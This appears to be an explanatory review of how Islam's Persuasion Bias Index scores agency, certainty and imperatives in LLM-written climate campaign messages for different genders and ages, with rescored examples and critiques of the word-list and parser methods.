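None of these scores is much use to an audit of targeted messages unless it describes the agency of the reader. Islam interprets high agency as empowering, and a message can only empower its readers by presenting them as able to act. In a biography, most verbs have the person described as their subject. A campaign message has several possible subjects, and many of its verbs have nothing to do with the reader:

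| Who or what acts | Example | Is the reader acting? |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | "You lead the switch to solar power" | Yes |
| The reader, in a command | "Join us today!" | Yes, if they comply |
| "We", including the reader | "we can champion renewable sources" | As part of a group |
| "We", meaning the sender | "We will cut your bills" | No |
| The reader's community | "Your community values sustainability" | Only indirectly |
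| A product or policy | "Renewable energy means cleaner air" | No |

Islam's examples show how far this can distort a score. GPT-4o wrote a message for women over 65 that received −1 for agency, the lowest possible score. The score appears to come from the verb "means" in "Renewable energy means cleaner air and better health", where the subject is renewable energy. The message also urges the women to "embrace a brighter future" and to join in, but neither phrase raised the score.

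Another message, for women aged 25 to 44, calls its readers "Midwest leaders" and "the change-makers our world needs". It also scored −1. The most likely cause is the verb "needs", whose subject is "our world". "Leaders" and "change-makers" are the clearest signs of agency in the message, but a list of verbs doesn't include them because they are nouns.

A message for young men scored 0.33, which is what two high-agency verbs and one low-agency verb would produce. Islam's highlighting suggests that the program counted "protects", "values" and "issues". The subject of "protects" is clean energy, and the subject of "values" is the reader's community. "Issues" is a noun in "Avoid respiratory issues", but the program seems to have treated it as the verb "to issue". If this is right, none of the three words describes something the young man does.

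If errors like these were equally common in messages to every group, they would mostly make the gap between groups harder to detect. But a model may choose different topics for different readers, and the topic affects the subjects of the verbs. For example, a model might write "Clean power drives growth" in a message to men about industry, and "Your family needs clean air" in a message to women about health. If "drives" counts as high agency and "needs" as low agency, the men's messages will score higher, although neither sentence gives the reader anything to do. An auditor might then report that the model empowers men more, even though it only gave them a different argument.

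BERTAgent also scores a sentence without recording whose agency it describes. It gives 0.58 to the sentence about the politician who "will lead us", in which the politician leads and "us" refers to the people being led. Wan and Chang's classifier has the same weakness, but this matters less in a biography than in a message.

Riveter's method is closer to what an audit needs because it assigns each verb to its subject. An auditor could report the verbs whose subject is "you" separately from those whose subject is the sender, the product or anyone else. The auditor would have to classify "we" by hand, or at least write a rule for it, because only the context shows whether it includes the reader.

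Commands such as "Join us today!" are harder to score because they have no stated subject for a program to find, even though English speakers understand the subject to be "you". The auditor could add a rule that assigns every command to the reader, but being told to act isn't clearly the same as being in control. "Lead the switch to solar power" gives the reader an important role and "Obey the new energy rules" gives the reader a subordinate one, but in both cases somebody else has decided what the reader should do. The rule would also let one word raise the PBI twice, once as a high-agency verb and once as an imperative.

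Separating the subjects also leaves fewer verbs to count. If many messages already contain no listed verb, even more will contain none with the reader as its subject. One solution is to add up the reader's verbs across all the messages for a group before calculating the ratio. If the messages to men contained 120 high-agency verbs and 30 low-agency verbs with the reader as subject, their score would be (120 − 30) / 150, or 0.6, however many messages had no such verb. But this gives more weight to messages with more of these verbs, so a handful of wordy messages could shift the result.

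## How is certainty measured in text?

Islam measured certainty much like agency, by counting words from two lists, one of words that express certainty and one of hedges. Many of the listed words are modal verbs, such as "can", "must" and "will". Each of these verbs has several senses, only some of which relate to certainty.

### Three kinds of modality

Modal words present an event as possible, necessary or desirable instead of reporting it. "You switched to solar" reports an event, while "You might switch to solar" and "You should switch to solar" do not. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (Pyatkin, Sadde and colleagues, 2021) reviews the three kinds of modality that language researchers have traditionally distinguished.

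Epistemic modality concerns how likely something is, judging by what the speaker knows, as in "The bus might be late". Deontic modality concerns what rules or duties require or allow, as in "You may park here". Dynamic modality concerns what someone is able or willing to do, as in "I can swim". "Must", "can" and "will" each belong to more than one kind:

| Verb | Epistemic | Deontic | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
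| must | "That must be the new wind farm" | "You must return the form by Friday" | Rare |
| can | "That can't be the right bill" | "Tenants can apply too" | "She can repair a heat pump" |
| will | "The panels will last 25 years" | "You will return the form by Friday" | "He will help anyone who asks" |

A measure of certainty should count modal verbs such as "must" only when they are epistemic. "You must return the form by Friday" puts pressure on the reader but doesn't make any claim sound more certain. Even the epistemic "must" is a doubtful sign of certainty, because people use it when they are working something out from clues, as in "That must be the new wind farm". Someone who knew would say "That is the new wind farm".

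"May" and "can" are also used to say that something happens in some cases, which is easy to confuse with doubt. In Pyatkin and colleagues' example, "Symptoms may include fever, cough or itches", "may" describes what an illness does to some patients, and a doctor could be completely sure of it. Similarly, "Smoking can cause cancer" is a confident statement, even though not every smoker gets cancer. But a doctor who writes that a patient "may have" a condition doesn't know whether the patient has it. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore separate possibilities that depend on facts about the world from those that depend on the speaker's knowledge.

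### The certainty ratio

If *C* is the number of certainty markers in a message and *D* is the number of hedges, then Islam's score is

certainty = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Like the agency ratio, the certainty measure runs from −1 (only hedges) to 1 (only certainty markers). Islam gives "will", "must", "shall", "definitely" and "certainly" as examples of certainty markers, and "might", "may", "could", "can", "perhaps" and "possible" as examples of hedges.

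"Solar will cut your bills and might raise the value of your home" scores 0 because it has one certain word ("will") and one uncertain word ("might"). Messages with no listed words also receive 0, although the formula is undefined for them. "Solar cuts your bills" therefore scores 0, even though a plain statement of fact is about as certain as a sentence can be.

Most of the messages in Islam's study seem to have scored 0. Islam does not report how many messages received each score, but the published figures allow an estimate. The average for GPT-4o's 220 messages to women was −0.1864, which corresponds to a total of −41. The averages for all the other gender and age groups also correspond to whole-number totals, which would be a strange coincidence unless nearly every message scored exactly −1, 0 or 1. Islam's t-tests reveal how widely the scores were spread, and combining the spread with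 the totals gives these approximate numbers:

| Model | Messages scoring −1 | Messages scoring 0 | Messages scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 377 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 121 | 307 | 12 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 95 | 337 | 8 |

The certainty score was designed as a scale, but for messages this short it works more like a yes-or-no measure of whether the message contains a listed hedge. Very few messages scored above 0. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether the list of hedges includes words like "can".

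### "Can" and "will" in Islam's examples

Islam prints excerpts from 24 scored messages, ten of which have a certainty score of −1. The only listed hedge in each of those ten excerpts is "can"; none contains "might", "may", "could", "perhaps" or "possible".

One of the ten is GPT-4o's message to women over 65, which includes the line "Together, we can ensure a sustainable world". The "can" here expresses ability, since replacing it with "are able to" barely changes the meaning, whereas "might" would make the statement tentative. The same message states without hedging that renewable energy "means cleaner air and better health", but that claim doesn't affect the score because it contains no listed word.

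Seven of the ten excerpts use "we can" in this way. In the other three, the subject of "can" is the reader's experience, the reader's legacy or clean energy. Mistral's question to men over 65, "Did you know clean energy can boost your health?", comes closest to a real hedge because it presents better health as possible without promising it to the reader.

Five of the printed messages score 1, and four of those contain a version of "will thank you", such as "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you". The phrase is grammatically a prediction, but its purpose is to be friendly. It implies that the reader will save money, but it commits the sender to much less than "You will save $300 a year" would. One of the four, which Llama wrote for young men, also includes "Pro-energy habits will supercharge your life", a strong claim that deserves a high certainty score.

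The fifth message, which Mistral wrote for men over 65, includes the promise "You'll save cash for fishing trips", followed by the question "Shall we?" The promise expresses certainty, but "shall" is also one of Islam's certainty markers, so the question alone could have given the message a score of 1.

Contractions can cause similar mistakes. "You can't lose with solar" is a confident promise, but a program that splits "can't" into "can" and "not" could count it as hedged.

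### Rescoring three messages

An auditor could count "can" as a hedge when it expresses possibility and ignore it when it expresses ability. Three of Islam's messages illustrate the effect, each with an original certainty score of −1 and a PBI of −1.80.

| Written for | Words containing "can" | Likely sense | New certainty score | New PBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 65 (GPT-4o) | "Together, we can ensure a sustainable world" | Ability | 0 | −0.80 |
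| Men over 65 (Mistral) | "clean energy can boost your health" | Possibility | −1 | −1.80 |
| Men aged 45–64 (Mistral) | "Your experience can power this change" | Unclear | 0 or −1 | −0.80 or −1.80 |

In the first message, removing "can" leaves no listed words, so the certainty score becomes 0 under Islam's rule for such messages and the PBI rises by a full point. The second message doesn't change. The third depends on who labels it, because "Your experience can power this change" could mean that the reader is able to power the change, or only that his experience might turn out to be useful.

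The three messages originally had identical scores, but under the new rule the first scores one point higher than the second because of the sense of a single word. A one-point change is large for this index, since the average PBI of GPT-4o's messages was 0.33 for women and 0.56 for men.

### Do women receive more hedged messages?

Islam concludes that messages to men are more assertive and less hedged. The most consistent evidence is the certainty scores, which were higher for men in all three models. A follow-up, *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026), reports an average gap of 0.129 across 660 pairs of messages that differed only in the intended reader's gender.

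The models used the listed words differently for men and women. But if most of the hedges were "can", as the printed examples suggest, this gap could have at least three explanations. When writing to women, the models may have expressed more doubt, described more benefits as possible instead of promised, or more often used the phrase "together, we can", which expresses no doubt.

The examples give some support to the last explanation. Of the ten messages that scored −1, five were for women and five for men. All five for women use "we can", compared with two of those for men. Ignoring the phrase would leave three hedged messages to men and none to women, reversing the pattern. The direction of the gap could therefore depend on how the auditor treats "we can", but Islam picked these ten messages from the extremes of the PBI, so they can't show what would happen in the full set.

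"Together, we can" is also a communal phrase because it presents the task as shared. The follow-up found more warm words in the messages to women. If the models appealed to togetherness more often in those messages, the certainty score would fall, and an auditor might report a difference in communion as a difference in confidence.

The errors with "will" probably matter less, since only about 24 of the 1,320 messages scored 1. But it would be premature to describe one group's messages as more hedged before recalculating the gap without counting "can" where it expresses ability.

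### Detecting hedges in context

Researchers have built programs that recognise hedges in context since long before chatbots. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2010 competition in which 23 teams tried to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. Two linguists had marked the hedges by hand, and a third person settled their disagreements.

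The organisers' list of typical hedges in biology includes "can", so Islam's choice to count it as a hedge has a precedent. That choice makes more sense in biology, where a sentence such as "This mutation can cause deafness" describes something that happens only sometimes, than in campaign slogans, which use the word differently.

Programs also did much better on biology than on Wikipedia:

| Task | Best F1 score (out of 100) |
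|---|---|
| Finding uncertain sentences in biology papers | 86.4 |
| Finding uncertain sentences in Wikipedia | 60.2 |
| Marking the hedge and the words it applies to in biology papers | 57.3 |

The best program for Wikipedia found only 52% of the uncertain sentences. Farkas and colleagues suggest that biologists hedge in fairly regular ways, while Wikipedia's writers are vague in many ways, such as "Some people claim" or "widely". The Wikipedia guidelines list "clearly" and "obviously" as possible warning signs, because writers can use them to cover for missing evidence. But a simple list of words that express certainty might include "clearly" as a sign of confidence.

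The last row of the table concerns the scope of a hedge, or the part of the sentence it applies to. In "Solar will cut your bills and might raise the value of your home", the hedge applies to the value of the home but not the bills. The certainty ratio reduces the sentence to 0, whereas a program that identified scope could report one certain claim and one hedged claim. Identifying scope would suit campaign messages well, but it is difficult. The competition counted an answer as correct only if it matched the hedge and the boundaries of its scope exactly, so a score of 57.3 understates how often the programs were nearly right.

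### Classifying the sense of a modal verb

Modal sense classification addresses the problem with "can" more directly. A program classifies the modal verb in a sentence as epistemic, deontic or dynamic. In 2016, Ana Marasović and Anette Frank trained a neural network to do this for "can", "could", "may", "must", "should" and "shall".

When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a similar network on the same data, it chose the right sense for 79% of sentences. Accuracy fell to 73% on a collection of news articles, and to 69% when they included other modal expressions, such as "necessary" and "plan". This method also gives each sentence only one label, so it can't label "can" and "might" separately in "Together, we can cut pollution, and your bills might fall".

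Pyatkin and colleagues proposed event-based modality detection. Their program finds each modal expression, classifies its sense and identifies the event it applies to. In "Together, we can ensure a sustainable world", it should label "can" as expressing ability and link it to "ensure". They trained it on about 11,000 sentences from news articles, in which experts had marked 8,318 modal expressions. Nearly half of the sentences contained at least one.

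The simplest version of their scheme divides modal meanings into priority, which covers rules, wishes and goals, and plausibility, which covers everything else. The program reached an F1 score of 93.3 out of 100 on the six modal verbs, but this would not help correct Islam's scores, because "we can" and "it might" both belong to plausibility. Separating them requires the more detailed scheme, which distinguishes what someone knows, what the world is like and what someone is able to do. With that scheme, the program's score on the six verbs fell to 78.5, compared with 73.5 for a baseline that always gave each word its most common label. The program scored 58.1 on modal expressions of all kinds.

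The program recognised ability better than any other sense, with an F1 score of 72.7, even though ability was the rarest sense in the training data. This is encouraging for an audit of "can". Context also provides much of the information needed to identify a sense. When the researchers hid the modal expression and left the rest of the sentence, a version of the program still chose the correct detailed sense 58% of the time, compared with 76% when the expression was visible.

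People also find the detailed senses hard to tell apart. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.89 for the two broad categories but only 0.49 for the most detailed ones. An auditor using the detailed scheme would have to expect some disagreement about messages like "Your experience can power this change".

None of this would solve the problem with "will thank you". The six verbs do not include "will", and a program that correctly labelled it as a prediction would still not detect that the phrase is mostly a pleasantry.

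Pyatkin and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and newer models may do better. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) studied how language models distinguish the senses of "may" and "must". It did not test "can", and it states that its findings may not apply to other modal verbs.

*The Deontic Gap* (2026) returned to counting words to study the language of obligation. Its list includes "must", "should", "have to" and "need to", so "You must act now" would count as obligation in this study and as certainty in Islam's. The paper notes that the same word can have different meanings, and it interprets its counts as a measure of which modal words appear in a text, not what each one means. Islam's certainty scores can be read with the same caution.

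### Rating whole sentences

Another approach is to ask people how certain a sentence sounds and train a model to predict their answers. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) did this with scientific findings from news articles and paper abstracts. Trained annotators rated the certainty of each finding on a six-point scale. Their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is just enough for tentative conclusions.

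The number of hedges in a finding had a correlation of only 0.55 with its certainty rating, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses strong doubt but contains no words from the researchers' list of hedges. The correlation might be weaker in ordinary text, because Pei and Jurgens chose many sentences for the hedges they contained.

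They then trained several models and compared their predictions with the human ratings. The second column covers a random sample of findings, which is closer to what a user would see in practice.

| Model | Correlation, full test set | Correlation, random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each hedge | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| All the words in the sentence | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT | 0.63 | 0.57 |

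SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, did best, but its predictions accounted for only about a third of the variation in the random sample. The model that used only hedges failed completely. This is surprising because a simple count of hedges had a correlation of 0.55, so the problem may be how the model used them.

Pei and Jurgens also asked annotators what each sentence was uncertain about. Doubt about whether something would happen, or about what people should do, lowered the overall certainty rating sharply. Doubt about an exact number or amount lowered it only slightly. By this standard, "Solar will save you about $300 a year" should sound much more certain than "Solar might save you $300 a year", although both express some uncertainty.

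The approach would suit campaign messages, because raters could recognise "Together, we can" as encouragement. But SciBERT was trained on scientific findings, which contain few slogans, so an auditor would need to collect new ratings and train a new model.

In the follow-up study, Islam tried general-purpose language models as judges. Instead of counting words from a list, a model read two messages and rated the difference in their certainty from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). The rating gives the size of the difference but not which message is more certain, so it can't show on its own whether men or women receive more hedged messages.

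Human ratings of this kind may not be very stable either. One person rated 160 pairs of messages for the follow-up, including eight that Islam secretly showed twice. The second certainty rating matched the first for only three of the eight pairs, and the two ratings differed by one point on average, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 3. The same person rated differences in warmth and in how strongly the messages pushed the reader to act more consistently. Eight pairs are too few to show how reliable people are, but an audit that relied on such ratings would need several raters.

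For Islam's messages, it may be easier to check the word "can" by hand. Only about 275 of the 1,320 messages scored −1, so a program could probably extract a few hundred sentences containing "can". Several people could label each use as ability, permission or possibility without knowing who the message was for. Recalculating the certainty scores from those labels would show how much of the gender gap comes from doubt and how much comes from statements of ability such as "together, we can".

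## How are commands and calls to action counted?

The third part of the PBI counts imperative verbs. Islam uses this count to capture "commands or calls to action", but a command is a grammatical form that a program can look for, while a call to action is a directive, which asks the reader to do something and can take many forms. In Islam's slides about the paper, persuasive framing concerns how strongly a message pushes for action, which is closer to a call to action.

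### Imperatives and directives

*Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) defines an imperative as having no subject and a verb in the bare form, as in "Call your reps". The term "directive" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who sorted utterances by what speakers use them to do.

Many directives are phrased as statements or questions rather than imperatives. "You should call an installer" and "It's time to switch" are grammatically statements, and "Shall we?", which ends one of Islam's messages, is a question. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (Jo, Visser and colleagues, 2020) studies arguments from the 2016 US presidential debates and from online comments about them. In its data, the question "Any specific examples?" is labeled a directive because the speaker wants somebody to provide some.

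Some imperatives barely direct anyone. "Enjoy your day" is a friendly way to end a message. In an example from Jo and colleagues, "Look at how unethical the meat production industry is" has the form of a command, but the speaker's purpose is to assert that the industry is unethical. A reader can follow "Imagine a home with no energy bills" just by thinking for a moment.

Linguists disagree about where the directive meaning of an imperative comes from. Ihara, in *Division of Labor between Semantics and Pragmatics of Canonical and Non-canonical Imperatives*, describes two groups of theories. In one group, the directive meaning comes mostly from context and use, while in the other, the meaning of the sentence itself includes something like a hidden "should".

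Counting imperatives would miss most requests in everyday English. *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists* (2018) cites the linguist Stephen Levinson's observation that English speakers rarely use the imperative to make requests. It also reports that only 31% of the things people said to an entertainment assistant began with a bare verb, so at most 31% were imperatives. Imperatives are much more common in campaign messages, where Islam's program counted about 2.2 per message.

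### How a parser finds an imperative

Islam used the dependency parser in spaCy, a free software package, to identify imperatives. The parser labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, then links it to the word it depends on. In "Call an installer today", "installer" and "today" both depend on "call". "Call" depends on no other word, so it is the root of the sentence.

Jo and colleagues state the usual rule that a sentence is imperative if its root is a bare verb with no explicit subject. "Call an installer today" is imperative under this rule. "You should call an installer" is not, because its root, "call", is a bare verb but has the subject "you".

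The rule goes wrong in several ways:

- **Nouns that look like verbs.** "Switch", "power", "fuel" and "boost" can all be either. If the parser reads "Switch" as a noun, it misses the command.
- **Coordinated verbs.** "Call an installer and ask for a quote" contains two commands but has only one root.
- **"Let's".** The root is "let", so the rule counts "Let's switch" as an imperative, although the sender is proposing to act too. "Let" was the most common root among the 191 imperatives that Jo and colleagues found, with 39 cases.
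- **Names.** In "See for yourself, Miss Zion", a parser tested by Hara, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring Difficulties in Parsing Imperatives and Questions*, chose "Zion" as the root. Targeted messages often address the reader in this way, as in "Southwest sisters (25–44), let's lead the charge!"
- **Opening phrases.** Hara and colleagues' parsers also stumbled over a sentence that began "To find the estimated net farm income, subtract", taking "find" as the root. "To cut your bills, switch to solar" has the same structure.
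- **Slogans without verbs.** "Lower bills, cleaner air" is not a command, but a parser could read "lower" as a verb and count it.
- **Stated subjects.** *A Lexicalized Tree Adjoining Grammar for English* points out that the subject of an English imperative is "you" whether or not the speaker says it. The rule misses emphatic commands such as "You call them right now!"

### How accurate is the method?

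Much of the difficulty comes from training parsers on news articles, which contain few commands. In a random sample of 700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, only seven included an imperative, according to *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists*.

When Hara and colleagues applied a program trained on news to imperatives from books and magazines, its accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell from 97.5% to 92.4%. Even when they supplied the correct labels, one parser made 33 errors about the root in 100 imperative sentences. Training it on other imperatives reduced these errors to nine.

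*A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity* (Elkahky, Webster and colleagues, 2018) tested four programs that label parts of speech on words that could be nouns or verbs. All four scored above 97% on news but only 58% to 74% on these words. When the ambiguous word came at the start of a sentence, where it was often a command, they scored 47% to 68%. Better training raised accuracy on these opening words to 90%. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so error rates in ordinary text should be lower.

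More recent figures come from Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, who classified sentences from conversations between children and adults. They counted "let's" and emphatic "you" commands as imperatives. The table gives the percentage of imperatives that each method identified:

| Method | Imperatives identified |
|---|---|
| Rules using a parser trained on similar conversations | 90.7% |
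| Rules using Stanza, a general-purpose parser | 88.8% |
| Classifier trained on numerical summaries of sentences | 69.2% |
| Rules using only word classes (noun, verb and so on) | 62.6% |

These percentages are consistent with a test containing 107 imperatives. If it had that many, the top two methods differed by only two sentences. The percentages do not measure how often a method mistook something else for an imperative. Padovani and colleagues say that some errors are unavoidable, because a lone verb can be either a command or a fragment of a longer sentence.

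Text written by a language model may be easier to classify than speech. The rules using only word classes correctly classified 92.4% of 800 model-written sentences of various types, about the same as the rules using a parser. Padovani and colleagues suggest that the model's sentences were more uniform. But they had asked the model for clear examples of each type, and sentences in a campaign message may be less clear.

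These tests all measured how well programs detect a grammatical form, and none used campaign messages. A program that identified every imperative would still miss "It's time to switch", which is a call to action without an imperative.

### Counting one message by hand

The invented message below has six sentences. The table compares how many imperatives the parser's rule would find, how many a careful reader would find, and how many directives the message contains.

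| Sentence | Parser's rule | Imperatives | Directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's time to switch to solar." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Call an installer and ask for a free quote." | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "You should do it before winter." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Lower bills, cleaner air." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Shall we?" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Enjoy the sunshine!" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

The parser's rule finds two imperatives, "call" and "enjoy", but only "call" is a request to do something for the campaign. The other four directives don't affect the score. If a model wrote "Switch to solar" to men and "It's time to switch to solar" to women, an imperative count would show a gap even though the request is the same.

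People could also disagree about the directive column. Someone could treat "You should do it before winter" as a repeat of the request to call an installer, or count the slogan as a hint. An auditor would need written rules for such cases and at least two people applying them independently.

### What did Islam's program count?

Islam does not report the number of imperatives in each message, but readers can calculate it from the published scores. The PBI adds 0.1 for each imperative, so subtracting the agency and certainty scores from the PBI and dividing the remainder by 0.1 gives the count.

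A Llama message for young men has a PBI of 1.30, an agency score of 0 and a certainty score of 1, which implies three imperatives. The printed excerpt contains only one, "let's get energized". Its other sentences are "Pro-energy habits will supercharge your life" and "Your future self will thank you!" Neither is a command, but the root of each is a bare verb ("supercharge" and "thank"). A program that did not check for a subject would count both as imperatives, for a total of three.

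The same explanation fits many of the other excerpts. For instance, the message containing "We can improve respiratory health" has one visible command but a count of two. If the parser made no mistakes, a program that ignored subjects would produce the recorded count for 14 of the 24 excerpts, compared with nine for a program that checked for them. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the excerpts may leave out other commands.

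If the explanation is right, the average of 2.2 imperatives per message includes ordinary statements. "Will thank you" would then raise the PBI twice, once through the certainty score and once through the imperative count. "We can" would lower the certainty score but raise the imperative count.

The counts for other excerpts are too low. One Llama message to young women contains five commands, including "Harness your potential and Fuel your passions", but has a count of three, which is what the rule gives if it ignores the second verb in each pair. Another message includes "Focus on what matters most" but has a count of zero, perhaps because the parser tagged "focus" as a noun. An auditor could catch all these errors by printing every verb the program counted and reading a sample.

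"Let's" should be listed separately in such a check. It appears in seven of the 12 excerpts for women and four of the 12 for men. The excerpts may not be typical, but if the full set follows the same pattern, counting "let's" as a command would make the messages to women look more commanding when they are more inclusive.

### Count, rate or yes-or-no?

Longer messages have more room for commands. If a model wrote the same message twice in a row, the agency and certainty scores would stay the same, because they are ratios, but the number of imperatives would double. The PBI therefore tends to give longer messages higher scores.

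Dividing the number of imperatives by the number of sentences adjusts for length, but it can also reverse a comparison. An eight-sentence message with two commands has more commands than a two-sentence message with one, but its rate is lower (0.25 compared with 0.5) because commands make up a smaller share of its sentences.

Message length could affect Islam's results. Mistral's messages averaged 2.30 imperatives for women and 2.10 for men, a statistically significant difference. If the messages to women had about 10% more sentences, the number of imperatives per sentence would be equal. The other two models also used slightly more imperatives for women, but those differences were not significant at the 5% level.

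Measuring commands per sentence also has problems. "Stop. Think. Switch." has three commands in three sentences, while the parser's rule counts "Stop, think and switch" as one command in one sentence, so both have a rate of 1. Counting commands per 100 words would avoid depending on punctuation, if the program also counted coordinated verbs such as "think" and "switch" in the second example.

A yes-or-no score records only whether a message contains a command. It is easy to interpret, and one wordy message can't distort it. But 22 of Islam's 24 excerpts have a count of at least one, so nearly every message would receive the same score. Yes-or-no scoring would work better for a specific kind of request, such as a request to contact a politician.

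*Mining Procedures from Technical Support Documents* (2018) used both the number of sentences containing an imperative and the density of imperatives in the text to identify instructions. An audit that reported both measures would show whether a gap came from longer messages or from more frequent commands.

### Do more commands mean more force?

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, first published in 1978, explains why the same grammatical form can be forceful or friendly. They argue that people want to be liked and to be free to act as they choose. A request threatens that freedom, and the threat grows with the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker and the size of the request.

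Speakers usually soften a serious threat. The message to the male teacher in Pauli and colleagues' study does this with a polite question and a "sir". A plain imperative can mean that the speaker has the authority to insist, but there are other reasons for not softening a request:

| What the imperative can signal | Example | Why the sender doesn't soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "Return the form by Friday" | The sender can require it |
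| Urgency | "Apply now, the grant ends tonight" | Speed matters more than politeness |
| Familiarity | "Come with me on Saturday" | The sender and reader are close |
| An offer | "Have a free energy check on us" | The reader benefits |

All four examples add the same 0.1 to the PBI, but only the first relies on the sender's power over the reader. Brown and Levinson treat "let's" as a way of being friendly, because it includes the speaker in the activity. A message with many imperatives could therefore be bossy, urgent, chatty or generous. (Whether bossy messages put readers off is a separate question.)

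Islam's results by age give mixed support to the idea that imperatives signal familiarity. The models' messages to young adults were the least formal, so if imperatives signal familiarity, those messages should also have contained more of them than messages to people over 65. This was true of GPT-4o (2.49 against 2.17 on average) and Llama (2.37 against 1.96), but Mistral's messages to young adults contained fewer (1.87 against 2.42).

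The theory also suggests that these averages are hard to interpret, because it depends on the relationship between two people and Islam's prompts varied the reader, the topic and the region but not the sender. "Call your reps" could come from a friend, a charity or an oil company. An auditor could name different senders in otherwise identical prompts, then ask readers whether each command sounded like an order, a warning, a friendly suggestion or an offer.

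## What is the Persuasion Bias Index, and what did it find?

The Persuasion Bias Index (PBI) is the sum of a message's agency, certainty and imperative scores. Islam used it to compare messages that three language models wrote for different readers. In all three models, the messages to men had a higher average PBI, although one of the gaps was small enough to be due to chance. The PBI did not vary consistently with age.

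### The prompts

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1. Each prompt first defined "pro-energy" as supporting oil, gas, coal and fracking, and "clean-energy" as supporting renewable energy. It then asked for a 50-word message encouraging a particular kind of reader, such as "Senior (65+), Male", to adopt one of the two positions.

Islam used two versions of the prompt. The minimal version gave only the reader's gender and age group and the position to promote. Two genders, four age groups and two positions make 16 prompts, so the three models wrote 48 messages in total. The context-rich version added one of five US regions and a theme. Pro-energy messages had five possible themes, including patriotism, and clean-energy messages had six, including animals and human health. These combinations produced 440 prompts and 1,320 messages. Each model wrote 220 of these messages per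 gender and 110 per age group.

Each context-rich message to a man is paired with a message to a woman, generated from a prompt that differs only in the reader's gender. But each model answered each prompt only once, so a difference between the two messages could be due to chance.

Llama also seems to have misread some of the prompts. "Pro-energy" is an unusual term for supporting fossil fuels, and one of Llama's pro-energy messages promises women over 65 "mobility and reduced fatigue", as if the term meant their own energy levels. Another message in the collection, to women aged 45 to 64, recommends "Pro-Energy habits" and mentions LED bulbs, which sounds more like advice on saving electricity. Islam assigned the same position for men and women, but messages like these don't argue for it. If a model misread the term more often when writing to one group, part of any gap between groups would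 come from the change of subject.

### From message to score

The full formula is

PBI = agency ratio + certainty ratio + 0.1 × number of imperatives

Each ratio can add or subtract at most 1. The number of imperatives has no upper limit, but multiplying it by 0.1 keeps its contribution small, at about 0.2 for an average message.

GPT-4o's message to men aged 18 to 24 about clean energy and health has a PBI of 1.53. The table shows the simplest counts that produce the scores Islam published.

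| Part | Likely counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Two high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb | (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) | 0.33 |
| Certainty | One certainty marker ("will"), no hedges | (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) | 1.00 |
| Imperatives | Two | 0.1 × 2 | 0.20 |
| **PBI** | | 0.33 + 1.00 + 0.20 | **1.53** |

The excerpt contains two commands, "embrace renewables" and "Avoid respiratory issues", but the published highlighting suggests the program may have counted "thank" as a command instead of "Avoid". The word "will" in the closing phrase, "will thank you", contributes nearly two-thirds of the score. Without that phrase, the PBI would be 0.53, or 0.43 if the program counted "thank".

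The printed examples score from −1.80 to 2.30. Messages to women scored lower on average, but the highest-scoring example is one Mistral wrote for women over 65, which begins "Save money and our planet!"

Islam interprets a positive PBI as agentic, directive persuasion and a negative one as hedged or deferential persuasion. In Islam's slides, a higher score means a "persuasive framing advantage". In the follow-up study, Islam more cautiously treats the PBI as "an operational linguistic score, not a full measure of persuasion".

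### Results for men and women

For each model, Islam compared the 220 messages to men with the 220 to women. The p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if gender made no difference. The last column gives each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual messages vary. A positive number means messages to men scored higher.

| Measure | Model | Women | Men | p-value | Gap in standard deviations |
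|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBI | GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.0017 | 0.30 |
| | Llama | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.20 |
| | Mistral | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Certainty | GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.35 |
| | Llama | −0.32 | −0.18 | 0.0025 | 0.29 |
| | Mistral | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.0035 | 0.28 |
| Agency | GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 0.23 |
| | Llama | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.20 |
| | Mistral | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
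| Imperatives per message | GPT-4o | 2.35 | 2.20 | 0.092 | −0.16 |
| | Llama | 2.17 | 2.10 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 2.10 | 0.033 | −0.20 |

Only certainty shows a clear gap in the same direction in all three models, although many of the hedges that contribute to this gap may be uses of "can" as in "together, we can". Agency was higher for men in GPT-4o but slightly higher for women in the other two models. All three models used more imperatives when writing to women, so the study does not support the idea that men receive more commands.

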